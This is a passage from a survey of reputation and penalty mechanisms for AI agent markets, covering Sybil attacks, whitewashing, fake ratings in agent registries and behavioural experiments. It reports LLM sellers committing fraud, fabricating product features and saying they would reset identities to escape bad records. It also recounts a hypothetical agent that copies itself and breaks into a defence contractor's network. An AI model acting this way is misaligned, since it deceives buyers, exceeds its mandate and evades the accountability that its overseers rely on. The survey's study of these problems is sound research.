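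The size of an arena also matters. If one pseudonym covers every auction site, a cheat cannot start again on another one under a new name, but a seller of sex toys may not want to use the same name to sell children's toys. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes a newer version of the scheme, in which each issuer aims to give a person only one credential. The holder gets a separate pseudonym for each website, and the websites cannot use the credential to link these pseudonyms, even if they cooperate with the issuer. This protects privacy, but a cheat can escape a bad record on one site by moving to another.

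### Deposits and the value of a good name

When nobody checks who is behind a name, a market can ask for a deposit that a cheat forfeits. Friedman and Resnick mention this option but see an advantage in entry fees, because keeping a player's deposit requires someone to decide whether he cheated. On blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, this deposit is usually called a stake.

Deposits matter more when customers trust an agent with large sums. Every deal in Friedman and Resnick's market is the same size, but in the model by Gatta and colleagues (see the first section), an agent with a better record can steal more.

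Let v be the value of the business that an agent's reputation brings in each period, on a scale where 1 is the most that any agent can attract. An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit. A cheat takes a share θ of one period's business, pays K to set up again under a new name, and starts over with a newcomer's business, v₀. In the simplest case, reputations change so slowly that v stays the same. If the agent then stays honest under its new name, the two choices are worth

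honesty: fv/(1 − δ)

cheating: θv − K + δfv₀/(1 − δ).

Gatta and colleagues give an example with a fee of 6 per cent, a cheat who can take 70 per cent, and a new name that costs K = 0.05 and starts with business of v₀ = 0.01. If δ is 0.9, honesty is worth 0.6v to an agent with business v, and cheating is worth 0.7v − 0.0446, so cheating is worth more once v is above about 0.446. Below that level, an agent stays honest because a new name would cost more than it would gain by stealing instead of staying honest. If new names cost nothing, cheating is worth more at every level of business, because the agent can steal again under each new name.

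Now suppose the agent must post a stake worth a share s of the business it handles. A cheat loses the stake, so it keeps only θ − s of each unit. If locking up the money costs an honest agent a for each unit of stake, its fee falls from f to f − as. With a = 0.03, the model gives these results:

| Cost of a new name (K) | Stake (s) | When cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | always |
| 0 | 10% | always |
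| 0.05 | none | when v is above about 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 5% | when v is above about 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 10% | never |

In this example, a stake works well when new names have a modest cost, but a 10 per cent stake is not enough when they are free. A larger stake can also make cheating relatively more attractive to an agent with a lot of business, if a is greater than 1 − δ. Gatta and colleagues prove that in the simplest case this effect never turns an honest agent into a cheat, as long as the cost of the stake stays below the fee. They also find that honest agents may put less effort into their work when the stake is higher, because they earn less from each unit of business. They therefore recommend a stake no larger than needed to prevent cheating.

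A cheat with thousands of good ratings may not need a new name, because one theft may barely lower its average and it can keep trading as before. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is generally more attractive when a cheat can keep part of its old reputation than when it has to start again. A website's records can therefore become much less effective at deterring cheating if old praise outweighs a recent theft.

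These results come from a model whose numbers Gatta and colleagues chose for illustration. They leave comparing the model with real markets for AI agents to later work. They also assume that a cheat always forfeits its stake. If a market caught only half of all thefts, it would have to double the stake to take the same amount from a cheat on average, and honest agents would have to lock up twice as much money.

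## What happens to ratings when one actor can hold many names at once?

A whitewasher drops one name and takes another, but an actor can also keep many names at once and pretend they belong to different people. A seller with 50 accounts can give one of them 49 good reviews, or give a rival 50 bad ones. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities.

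Treating newcomers worse until they build a good record limits whitewashing but does much less against Sybil attacks. In most real markets, a cheat can have his accounts buy from one another and report that every deal went well, until they all look like established traders. He could not do this in Friedman and Resnick's model, where players meet at random and cannot choose their partners.

An actor can also use false names to pressure someone, even where there are no ratings. Suppose a volunteer who maintains free software is slow to accept a stranger's change. The stranger could open ten accounts and use them all to complain about the delay.

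### Showing that two names belong to two people

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur studied networks that store copies of a file on several strangers' computers. The copies protect the file's owner only if the strangers are different people. Douceur argues that the owner can check this only by asking a trusted authority, testing the strangers, or relying on strangers the owner has already accepted. He concludes that without an authority, the other two methods fail in any large network.

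A test can show that two names belong to different actors only if one actor could not pass it under both. The owner might give every name a different puzzle and one minute to solve it. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest computer that an honest participant uses, so an attacker with 1,000 times as much computing power can solve 1,000 puzzles in that minute and pass for 1,000 people. If the owner tests names at different times, an attacker with even a weak computer can pass for any number of people by solving the puzzles one after another.

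The owner must therefore test all the names at once, and keep testing to catch any that slipped through. Douceur suggests he might do this by giving each name a large, unique file to store and asking for random parts of it from time to time. But this works only if the file fills most of each computer's storage, which leaves little room for anything else.

Letting accepted names vouch for new ones makes the problem worse. Suppose a network accepts any name that ten accepted names vouch for. An attacker who gets ten names accepted can then add as many more as he likes. Even an attacker with one weak computer can exploit honest members who test newcomers at different times. If there are 1,000 such members, he can present a different name to each of 100 groups of ten in turn, and end up with 100 names that each have ten honest members to vouch for them.

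Some networks depend on an authority implicitly. One that counts internet addresses, for example, relies on the organisations that hand them out, and becomes vulnerable if addresses become easy to get. Many later researchers accepted Douceur's conclusion. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* covers 90 papers, and about half of them either recommend certification by an authority or offer no solution. But Douceur's argument leaves room for a more modest goal. A market may not need to prove that every name belongs to a different person if it can make false names useless or too expensive.

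### Copying the ratings of honest people

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation function resists Sybil attacks, in which one actor uses false names to influence scores. The only exceptions are trivial functions, such as one that gives everyone the same score. A reputation function is a formula that turns the record of who rated whom into a score for every name. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, so that relabelling the names would only relabel the scores. A count of good ratings is symmetric, and so is PageRank, the formula behind Google's original search engine, which gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages.

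Suppose that in a small market, Bea and Carl have both praised Ann, Ann has praised Bea, and nobody has praised Dan. Dan opens four accounts called Ann2, Bea2, Carl2 and Dan2, and makes them praise one another in the same pattern. The record now has two identical halves, so any symmetric function, meaning one that scores accounts by the pattern of praise and ignores their names, must give Ann2 the same score as Ann. If Ann was in first place, Dan now owns an account tied with hers, although no honest person has praised him. If he makes 99 copies of the market, he owns 99 of the 100 accounts tied for first place, and a buyer who picks one of them at random has a 99% chance of picking his.

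Dan can sometimes manage with fewer accounts. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger version of the theorem that holds even if each actor can add only one extra name.

### Fake ratings of AI agents

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for AI agents from the first section, came into use in January 2026. It has three public lists, or registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes the agent's services. An owner can transfer the number to someone else, and the ratings stay attached to it.
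- The Reputation Registry lets anyone rate an agent except its owner or operator. Raters need not show that they have ever used it.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the first two registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the three blockchains. By then 173,473 agents had registered, but on each blockchain only 3 to 15 per cent had a valid file that listed a service.

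An owner can get around the ban on rating his own agent by opening another account. The standard's designers knew this could happen. Anyone who asks the registry for an agent's average rating must choose which reviewers to include, and the standard warns against including everyone. The designers expected other systems to identify trustworthy reviewers, but those systems did not yet exist.

An average of all the ratings is a symmetric function, and attacking it is much easier than copying a whole market. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and 100 is the highest rating possible. To raise the average to a target τ, an attacker needs

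n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

perfect ratings. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more to reach 90, and the median agent on each blockchain needs only one. In fact the registry enforces no practical maximum or minimum. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut that average to zero.

Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by tracing where each reviewer's account first got its money and flagging groups of accounts that shared a source.

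| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

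Accounts funded from the same source may not be controlled by one actor, since a company might fund accounts for many unrelated customers. But other evidence also points to fakes. Some of the largest groups worked through long lists of agents, repeating the same scores and labels. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. At least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

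Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether anyone lost money by trusting a fake rating. There may have been little to steal so far, because the median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments, though that is still 259 times the cost of a rating.

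### Measuring trust from one starting point

Cheng and Friedman's theorem does not apply to a formula that treats one name as special. Suppose a buyer called Eve trusts Bea, and the market calculates scores from Eve's position. Eve's trust can pass through Bea to Ann, because Bea has praised Ann, but it cannot reach Ann2, because nobody Eve trusts, directly or through others, has praised any of Dan's accounts.

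One such formula treats each rating as a pipe with a limited capacity. A seller's score is the largest amount of trust that can flow from Eve to that seller. Suppose Dan does an honest job for Ann, and she gives him a rating with a capacity of 2. All the trust that reaches his accounts must come through that pipe, so none of them can score more than 2, however many he opens.

Dan may still be able to overtake a rival by lowering the rival's score. Suppose Eve trusts Dan with a capacity of 2 and Ann with a capacity of 1, and Dan's praise of Ann has a capacity of 2. Ann scores 3 and Dan scores 2. Dan then opens a second account that nobody trusts and moves his praise of Ann to it. Ann's score falls to 1, and Dan is ahead. Loiseau lists another formula, PathRank, that prevents this too. It ranks sellers by the shortest path of trust from Eve, where stronger trust counts as a shorter distance.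 Anyone on the shortest path to Ann is closer to Eve than Ann is. If Dan ranks below Ann, he is not on that path, so moving his praise cannot lower her score. The disadvantage is that only the best path counts, so a hundred good recommendations may count no more than one.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies flow to x402, a payment system that AI agents use to buy online services, with payments in place of ratings. Trust flows from a buyer to the providers it has already paid, then to those providers' other customers, and then to the other providers those customers have paid. An attacker's fake customers can pay his own service at almost no cost, because he keeps the money. But to receive any trust, they must also pay providers that the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars on such payments can get a score of at most m, however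 many accounts he has.

The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the buyer's existing providers and has no honest customers. An attacker could violate the second assumption by offering a good, cheap service for a few months before cheating. Payments also show only that someone bought a service, not whether they were satisfied with it.

Ramji and colleagues tested their formulas on 813 buyers who later tried a new provider. They checked how often each formula had ranked that provider first, and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers.

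| Formula | How often it put the buyer's next choice first | Cost of taking first place |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Maximum flow predicts badly because it gives many providers the same score, and 78 per cent of buyers see such ties. No provider can score more than the buyer has spent, so several often tie at that limit. The amplified version raises the limit when several of the buyer's fellow customers have paid the same new provider. It predicts about as well as counting shared customers and costs 23 times as much to attack. The attack costs a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent, but fooling only the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, would cost $291.

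A fixed starting point also leaves out newcomers. A new buyer has no trusted providers to start from, and a new provider has no score until a connected customer tries it. This matters a lot in the market that Ramji and colleagues studied, because only 3,656 of its 136,646 buyers paid anyone again the following month.

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation cannot govern AI agents based on language models, partly because their names cost nothing to create. That part of the argument seems too strong, because fake customers on x402 have to spend real money to affect an amplified-flow score, even though names there are almost free. The paper also objects that the software behind a name can change at any time, a problem that a better rating formula does not solve.

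### Making names scarce

A market can also make it harder to get many names in the first place. Every method puts some burden on honest people.

| Method | What it costs an honest entrant | Can software meet it in bulk? |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | The price of one name | Yes, if its operator can pay |
| Computing work | Time and electricity | Yes, and faster computers get more names |
| Stake | The use of the money while it is locked up | Yes, if its operator has enough money |
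| Vouching | Time spent finding members who will vouch | Hard at first, easy once enough false names are inside |
| Personhood credential | A visit or a check of documents or body, and some privacy | Not by itself, but its operator can borrow or buy people's credentials |

The first three methods put a price on each name. Honest people pay it once and an attacker pays it for every name, so a price works well when each name has little influence but badly when one name is enough. On Base, one fake rating is usually enough to lift an agent's average to 90, but the median agent has received only $0.70, so charging $1 per rating would make most attacks unprofitable. However, the median payment on x402 is one cent, and few honest customers would pay $1 to review a one-cent service. A low price lets attackers buy many names. Some fake account verifications cost 8 cents, and at that price a thousand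 names cost only $80.

A market that requires stakes can give each name influence in proportion to the money behind it, so an attacker gains nothing by dividing his money among a hundred names. The rich then have more influence than the poor. *Who Watches the Watchmen*, a review of ways to prove personhood, calls such systems "one-dollar-one-vote" and argues that democratic decisions need one vote per person. Penalties can still give an attacker a reason to split his stake, for example to keep some of his names out of an attack and protect the money behind them. Chitra, Penna and Schneider study networks where one stake can back several services in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, and prove that no penalty rule there can prevent both this kind of attack and the kind in which several of the attacker's names take part.

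Vouching is easy for people who already know members, but it can shut out honest strangers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes programs such as SybilRank, which look for groups of accounts that have few links to honest users. These programs assume that honest users are well connected to one another and rarely accept a fake as a friend. Attacks at the edge of the network, where honest users have few links, can defeat some of these programs. Software that can hold friendly conversations with thousands of people at once would also make it less safe to assume that honest users rarely befriend fakes.

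The personhood credentials from the previous section limit each person to one name without charging for it. An issuer might enforce this by checking identity documents or scanning people's eyes, which makes it the central authority that Douceur thought necessary. Another method is the "pseudonym party", where everyone who wants a credential gathers in person at the same time and each receives one. This meets Douceur's conditions unusually well, because the test is simultaneous and even the richest attacker has only one body. But some people are too ill, too busy or too far away to attend.

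An AI agent can't attend such a party in person, but it could use a pseudonym that belongs to the person it works for. A registry could then count at most one rating per person, however many agents that person runs. Xiong and colleagues recommend this kind of limit for ERC-8004. Where no credential exists, they suggest treating accounts funded from the same source as one reviewer. An attacker could still pay people to lend their credentials, so a fake rating would cost whatever they charged.

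## Do records and penalties change behaviour in experiments?

The theory so far assumes that agents weigh what they could gain by cheating now against what they would lose later. Experimenters can check this by changing one condition at a time, such as whether players can punish each other or must keep the same name. These changes often have large effects on how people behave. Language models, the programs behind most current AI agents, respond less predictably, and it is harder to tell why.

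### Paying to punish

Many of these experiments use a public goods game. In a common version, four players get 20 tokens each and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gets 1.6 tokens but the person who gave it gets back only 0.4. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone gives everything, and with 20 if nobody gives anything. A free rider is a player who keeps his own tokens and still gets a share of what others give.

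In an experiment with 112 students, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) let players see what the others gave and then punish them by paying to reduce their earnings. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, players gave 38 per cent of their tokens when they could not punish and 85 per cent when they could. In groups whose members changed every round, they gave 19 per cent and 58 per cent.

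Fehr and Gächter's second experiment, from 2002, never put any two of its 240 students together more than once. A player could spend one token to take three from another player. If the punished player then gave more, only his later partners could benefit, not the punisher. Yet 84 per cent of the students punished somebody at least once. Unlike the enforcer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, they would have lost nothing by not punishing, and Fehr and Gächter thought the students punished out of anger at free riders.

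People also punish those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game with 1,120 people in 16 cities. In some cities, players often punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. When players could punish, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. The power to punish therefore supports cooperation only if people mostly use it against free riders.

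Punishment is also expensive, because each token spent on it destroys three more. In ten-round games it can cost groups more than they gain from higher contributions. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton found in 2008 that when the game lasted 50 rounds, groups with punishment earned more than groups without it, since players eventually gave a lot and rarely punished. People also seem to learn the value of sanctions. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, 84 students chose in each of 30 rounds whether to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Most avoided it at first, but by the end 93 per cent had joined.

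### What a name is worth

A record can change behaviour even if nobody can fine the player it describes. Guo (2023), in *Doing Good in the Digital World*, had fixed groups of four play a public goods game for 32 rounds. Some groups saw only the total in the pot. Others also saw each contribution, either next to the player's identifier or in a list that did not show who gave what. Players gave everything in 17 per cent of choices when they saw only the total, 39 per cent with the list and 62 per cent with identifiers.

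Guo identified each player by a photograph, a cartoon that the player designed or a random three-digit number, and found no clear difference between them. This suggests that an identifier need not reveal who someone is, as long as it stays with the same player. Players could not change their numbers, so the numbers were more like the irreplaceable pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick proposed than like ordinary user names.

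Paul Resnick and colleagues (2006) measured what buyers on eBay would pay for a seller's good record. An established dealer in old postcards sold 200 matched pairs of lots, one of each pair under his usual name and the other under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 per cent more for lots under the established name. The seller and the goods were the same, so the difference came from the name and its record. The lower price under the new name is an example of the dues that newcomers pay. In a smaller test, one or two bad ratings made no clear difference to what buyers would pay a new seller, so a new seller had little reason to drop a slightly damaged name.

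Established sellers may have more to fear from a bad rating. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu (2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found that sales typically grew by 5 per cent a week before a seller's first bad rating and shrank by 8 per cent a week after it. They also found more complaints about sellers who were about to leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) puts that increase at 44 per cent. The increase fits the final-season problem from the first section. But Cabral and Hortaçsu did not assign the bad ratings at random, and some sellers may have left because their business was already failing.

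### Players who can hide

In *Endogenous Reputation Formation*, Kamei (2015) tested what happens when people can choose not to use their names. In the experiment, 236 students at the University of Michigan played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a random partner from the group each round. Two cooperators earned 25 points each, two defectors earned 10 each, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 30. After every round there was a 95 per cent chance of another.

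In Kamei's experiment, players cooperated 29 percentage points more often when they had fixed identification numbers that their partners could see than when they had none. Kamei let other players hide their numbers before each round, either for free or for 2 points, and choices they made while hidden did not go on their records.

| Who could see a player's record | Cost of hiding | How often players hid | Cooperation, compared with players who could not hide |
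|---|---|---|---|
| Past partners | Free | 39.5% | 31.9 points lower |
| Past partners | 2 points | 3.3% | No clear difference |
| Whole group | Free | 30.0% | 18.6 points lower |
| Whole group | 2 points | 2.9% | No clear difference |

Most players who hid meant to cheat. When hiding was free and only past partners could see the record, hidden players cooperated 5 per cent of the time. Free hiding cancelled the whole benefit of the numbers in those groups, but some of it survived when the whole group could see the record.

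The fee worked even though it was too small to make cheating unprofitable. A player who hid and cheated a cooperator still made 28 points, 3 more than he would have made by cooperating. A likely reason is that partners already defected more often against players who hid, so the fee added to an existing disadvantage. Kamei suggests that the fee also made hiding look more suspicious.

This is an easier problem than whitewashing because Kamei's players knew when a partner was hiding, whereas a whitewasher looks like an honest newcomer. Matthias Wibral let players change their identities in a trust game, in which one person hands over money and the other decides how much to return. According to Kamei, Wibral found that players who could do this trusted less and were less trustworthy.

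### Language models in the same games

In an early experiment with language models, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a donor game in 2024. In each round, one agent could give resources to another, who received twice as much. Donors saw some of the recipient's past choices, and the most successful agents passed their strategies on to the next generation. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to give generously. Groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash did less well, and those running on GPT-4o did worse still. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, the Claude groups earned even more, but the other groups did not.

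Those three models are now old, and later work has often left out reputation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) notes that studies of cooperation among language models rarely examine whether agents help others who have a record of helping.

Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose whether to join a group with sanctions. Its members could spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away. The agents' labels changed every round, so no individual could build a reputation. The last five rows of the table show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

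| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
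| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

Every reasoning model gave less on average than every non-reasoning model. But o3-mini gave more when it reasoned for longer, although it also made very small contributions more often at the highest setting. Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once each. They finished their tests in March 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the reasoning models in use at the end of 2026.

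These results also don't show that sanctions made the models cooperate, because the agents chose their own groups. A cooperative model might prefer a group with rewards. GPT-4o gave generously in a group that almost never punished anyone, and GPT-4o mini gave slightly more than GPT-4o despite avoiding sanctions in two rounds out of five. The people in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that language models deciding who deserves a good reputation also tend to be too forgiving to prevent exploitation in the long run.

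A better test is to impose punishment on some groups and not on others. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) did this with the game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter used, and compared Qwen 2.5 models with people. Punishment raised people's contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the models'. Qwen 2.5 is an old family, and the largest version Teo used is much smaller than today's leading models. Still, the result shows that a model can play a familiar game without responding to the penalty that changes how people play it.

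### Do the models weigh the loss?

A language model that behaves well under a penalty may be imitating human writing, which includes many descriptions of these games. It may treat the mention of a penalty for lying as a request to be honest. Or it may compare the gain from cheating with the loss. Only a model that makes this comparison can be expected to cheat less when the fine or the chance of paying it goes up, as the thief does in Becker's model of crime.

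One way to test whether an agent weighs future losses is to announce the final round, when such an agent should defect. The models Teo tested contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but they did not defect when the prompt pointed out the final round. Teo concludes that they had learned a general link between long games and cooperation and were not working out what to do in each round. Teo also describes a 2026 study by Affonso of 25 models in 38 games, in which the models switched to defecting in the last round. This is still weak evidence that they weighed future losses, because last-round defection is a textbook result that a model could repeat from memory.

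Experimenters can also test whether a penalty changes behaviour when it gives a calculating agent no reason to change. Lei and colleagues built a market that includes such a case, although they did not design it to test this. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A seller made $4 on a good product and $6 on a poor one advertised as good. In some markets, sellers could attach a warrant, a deposit of $8 that they lost if a buyer proved the advertisement false.

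About 13 per cent of sales were fraudulent with ratings alone, and 3 per cent when sellers could also use warrants. But warrants were optional, and buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer. A seller that noticed this could have sold poor goods without a warrant and kept the full $6. Ratings did not affect sales either, so a seller that cared only about profit would have cheated every time in both markets. The agents cheated much less, and warrants reduced cheating further, so they were responding to something other than actual losses. This may be partly because the prompt described the penalty for false advertising in detail.

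Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tried to separate the effect of losing sales from the effect of the prompt. Their merchants, which ran on four models, wrote advertisements for real products and often made up features. Instructions to be honest did not solve this. With one such instruction in the prompt, 63 to 80 per cent of the features the merchants added under competitive pressure were false. Yang and colleagues then lowered some merchants' ratings when customers complained, which reduced those merchants' sales. They also gave some merchants a short note when a rating had fallen. One version of the note was generic, and the other told the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have hurt them, without mentioning honesty.

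| Did false claims cost sales? | Note | Effect on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | (comparison group) |
| No | Generic, at the same moments | Almost none |
| Yes | Generic | Almost none |
| Yes | About reputation and sales | 17 to 62 percentage points lower, depending on the model |

Merchants that lost sales became more honest only when a note drew their attention to the loss. Telling them in every round that false claims would hurt their reputation and sales was less effective. Merchants who were told this often wrote that they should correct themselves, but about half of the features they added were still false. A model's written response to a penalty therefore does not reliably predict whether the penalty will change its behaviour.

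The experiment by Yang and colleagues doesn't quite establish their conclusion that merchants became honest out of self-interest, because every group that got the note about reputation also lost sales. The researchers report that when a similar note appeared every round, merchants became honest even if lying carried no penalty, so the wording may explain some of the change. A cleaner test would send the same note to two groups whose ratings had fallen, with the fall reducing sales for only one group.

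A low rating can protect buyers even if the seller ignores it, because fewer people buy from that seller. It works more like confinement than a threat, since it limits the seller's opportunities whether or not it changes their behaviour. But complaints are sometimes mistaken, and penalizing merchants for every complaint reduced honest merchants' sales by 9 per cent. When Yang and colleagues penalized merchants only for complaints above the normal rate of mistakes, honest merchants lost no sales.

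### Agents that can change their names

Few experiments let AI agents rename or copy themselves. Most have several copies of one model play against each other, but the number of players is fixed and each must keep its place. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) studies whether language models recognise themselves in a repeated public goods game. This concerns how an agent treats its copies, not what it would do if it could make more.

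The GPT-4o sellers in Lei and colleagues' market could wipe their ratings and start again. The researchers mention that some did, but their main figure comes from a hypothetical question. Asked to suppose that past fraud had earned them many bad reviews, on average 63 per cent of sellers said they would reset their identity. All the sellers said they would sell poor goods if the market were about to close and delete their reputations. The questions practically suggested these answers, and sellers gained nothing from a new name in the market itself, since every product sold regardless of ratings. The answers show that GPT-4o can recognise whitewashing as an option, but not how often it would choose it to escape a real loss.

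*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) made new names valuable but did not let the model decide when to use them. In its used-car market, one dishonest owner controlled up to nine of the 12 seller names, offered only cars in poor condition and described them as better than they were. Each name's rating was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When a rating fell below 0.3, a fixed rule replaced the name with a new one that started at 0.8. Friedman and Resnick's model predicts that a starting rating this high would encourage whitewashing.

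The buyers were three more recent models: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4. With three names, the dishonest owner took less than 5 per cent of the market's revenue. With nine names, three-quarters of the total, it took only 10 to 17 per cent, depending on the buyers' model. But buyers also made about 40 per cent fewer offers, so honest sellers may have lost business too.

Buyers could judge sellers by prices, descriptions and their memory of their own purchases, as well as by ratings. Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings and dishonest ones averaged 0.4 to 0.5, but Karten and colleagues found that buyers did not use this difference consistently. When six names were dishonest, telling Gemini buyers to check each seller's rating and price against the description cut the dishonest owner's share of revenue by about 30 per cent.

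## Who bears the penalty when the offender has identical copies?

If a trader hides behind nine names, a court that finds him can punish him for everything he did under all of them. Copies of an AI agent are harder to deal with because each running copy, or instance, makes its own decisions, and a penalty on one may not matter to the others.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent, a future version of Anthropic's Claude, speed up his internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in this group used default passwords to get into a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist. One program that approved a connection identified itself as a particular build of Claude, and nobody admits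 to having started it.

The eighteen copies of Claude could count as one agent, since they started out identical, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a court might want to establish. "Thin" identity links an act to the human behind it, much as banks must know who owns an account. "Thick" identity links the act to the lasting set of goals that produced it.

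Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is not enough, because people cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do. If a shop worker murders someone, the law can punish the worker along with the shop or instead of it. The worker knew what he was planning and could have stopped himself without effort or expense. They want the law to put the same kind of pressure on AI agents, and they propose a new type of company, the A-corp, to make this possible.

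A penalty has to influence the goals behind the act, and those are hard to see from outside. Two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as one individual. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes several candidates from research on which AI systems might deserve moral concern, including the single instance, the character a model plays, and a self built around memories of its past.

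### One copy or all of them

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator runs 50 identical copies of an agent in a market, and each copy's access is worth 100. A copy can gain 10 by cheating. The market catches one cheating copy in five and shuts it out, so the expected loss from cheating is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is more than the gain.

Copying weakens the penalty if the market shuts out only the instance that cheated. The operator can replace that instance with an identical copy for 1, so the expected loss falls to 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and cheating is easily profitable. But if the market shuts out all 50 copies and any new ones, copying raises the expected loss to 0.2 × 50 × 100 = 1,000.

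An operator who gives every copy the same instructions has good reason to fear the larger penalty. If all 50 copies cheat once, he gains 500. But the chance that the market catches none of them is only about 1 in 70,000, so he will almost certainly lose 5,000.

Copies that decide separately may behave worse. If a copy gains 10 from cheating and values only its own access, it stays honest when no other copy cheats, because its expected loss is 20. If it expects four others to cheat, it cheats too, because the market will probably shut out the whole type anyway and one more cheat adds only about 8 to its expected loss. Even a copy that valued the access of all 50 would cheat if it expected 21 others to. The market could avoid this by adding to the penalty for each further copy it catches.

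### What the agent values

The effect of a penalty on one copy also depends on what that copy values.

| What the agent values | Fine | Deletion of one copy | Confinement of one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own continuation | Deters if it needs the money to keep running | Deters strongly | Deters only if it also values what it could do outside |
| The survival of its copies | Deters if the copies need the money to keep running | Costs it one copy among many | Costs it nothing, since every copy survives |
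| A goal that any copy can pursue | Deters if the goal needs the money | Costs it the price of a replacement | Costs it the price of a replacement |

A fine can deter in all three cases, which fits Arbel and colleagues' argument that agents need resources whatever their goals. But the court must be able to seize all the money that the copies can use. In the first section, Betty did not care what happened to her twin, Anna. Arbel and colleagues also imagine a version in which both twins are content if either gets what she wants. Anna then confesses to whatever Betty does, and gives her own savings to Betty before a court can seize them. To deter these twins, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

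The threat of deletion may not deter an agent that regards a restored backup as itself, even if it values its own continuation. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026) describes hypothetical AI people who pay for a backup every year. If one of them were deleted and then restored from the latest backup, it would lose at most a year of memories.

An agent might also care about its copies. *Never forget where you came from* (Moore and Gottlieb) summarises the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that a copy of me would not be me, but I would have just as much reason to care about it as about my own future self. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) gives a more practical reason. An agent that is going to make two copies and cares equally about both would want them to care about each other, and might train them to do so.

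Some goals can be achieved only by the copy that holds them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it, and Arbel and colleagues suggest that an agent trained to be helpful may want to help the user itself. Confining that copy would then defeat its goal even if another copy completed the task.

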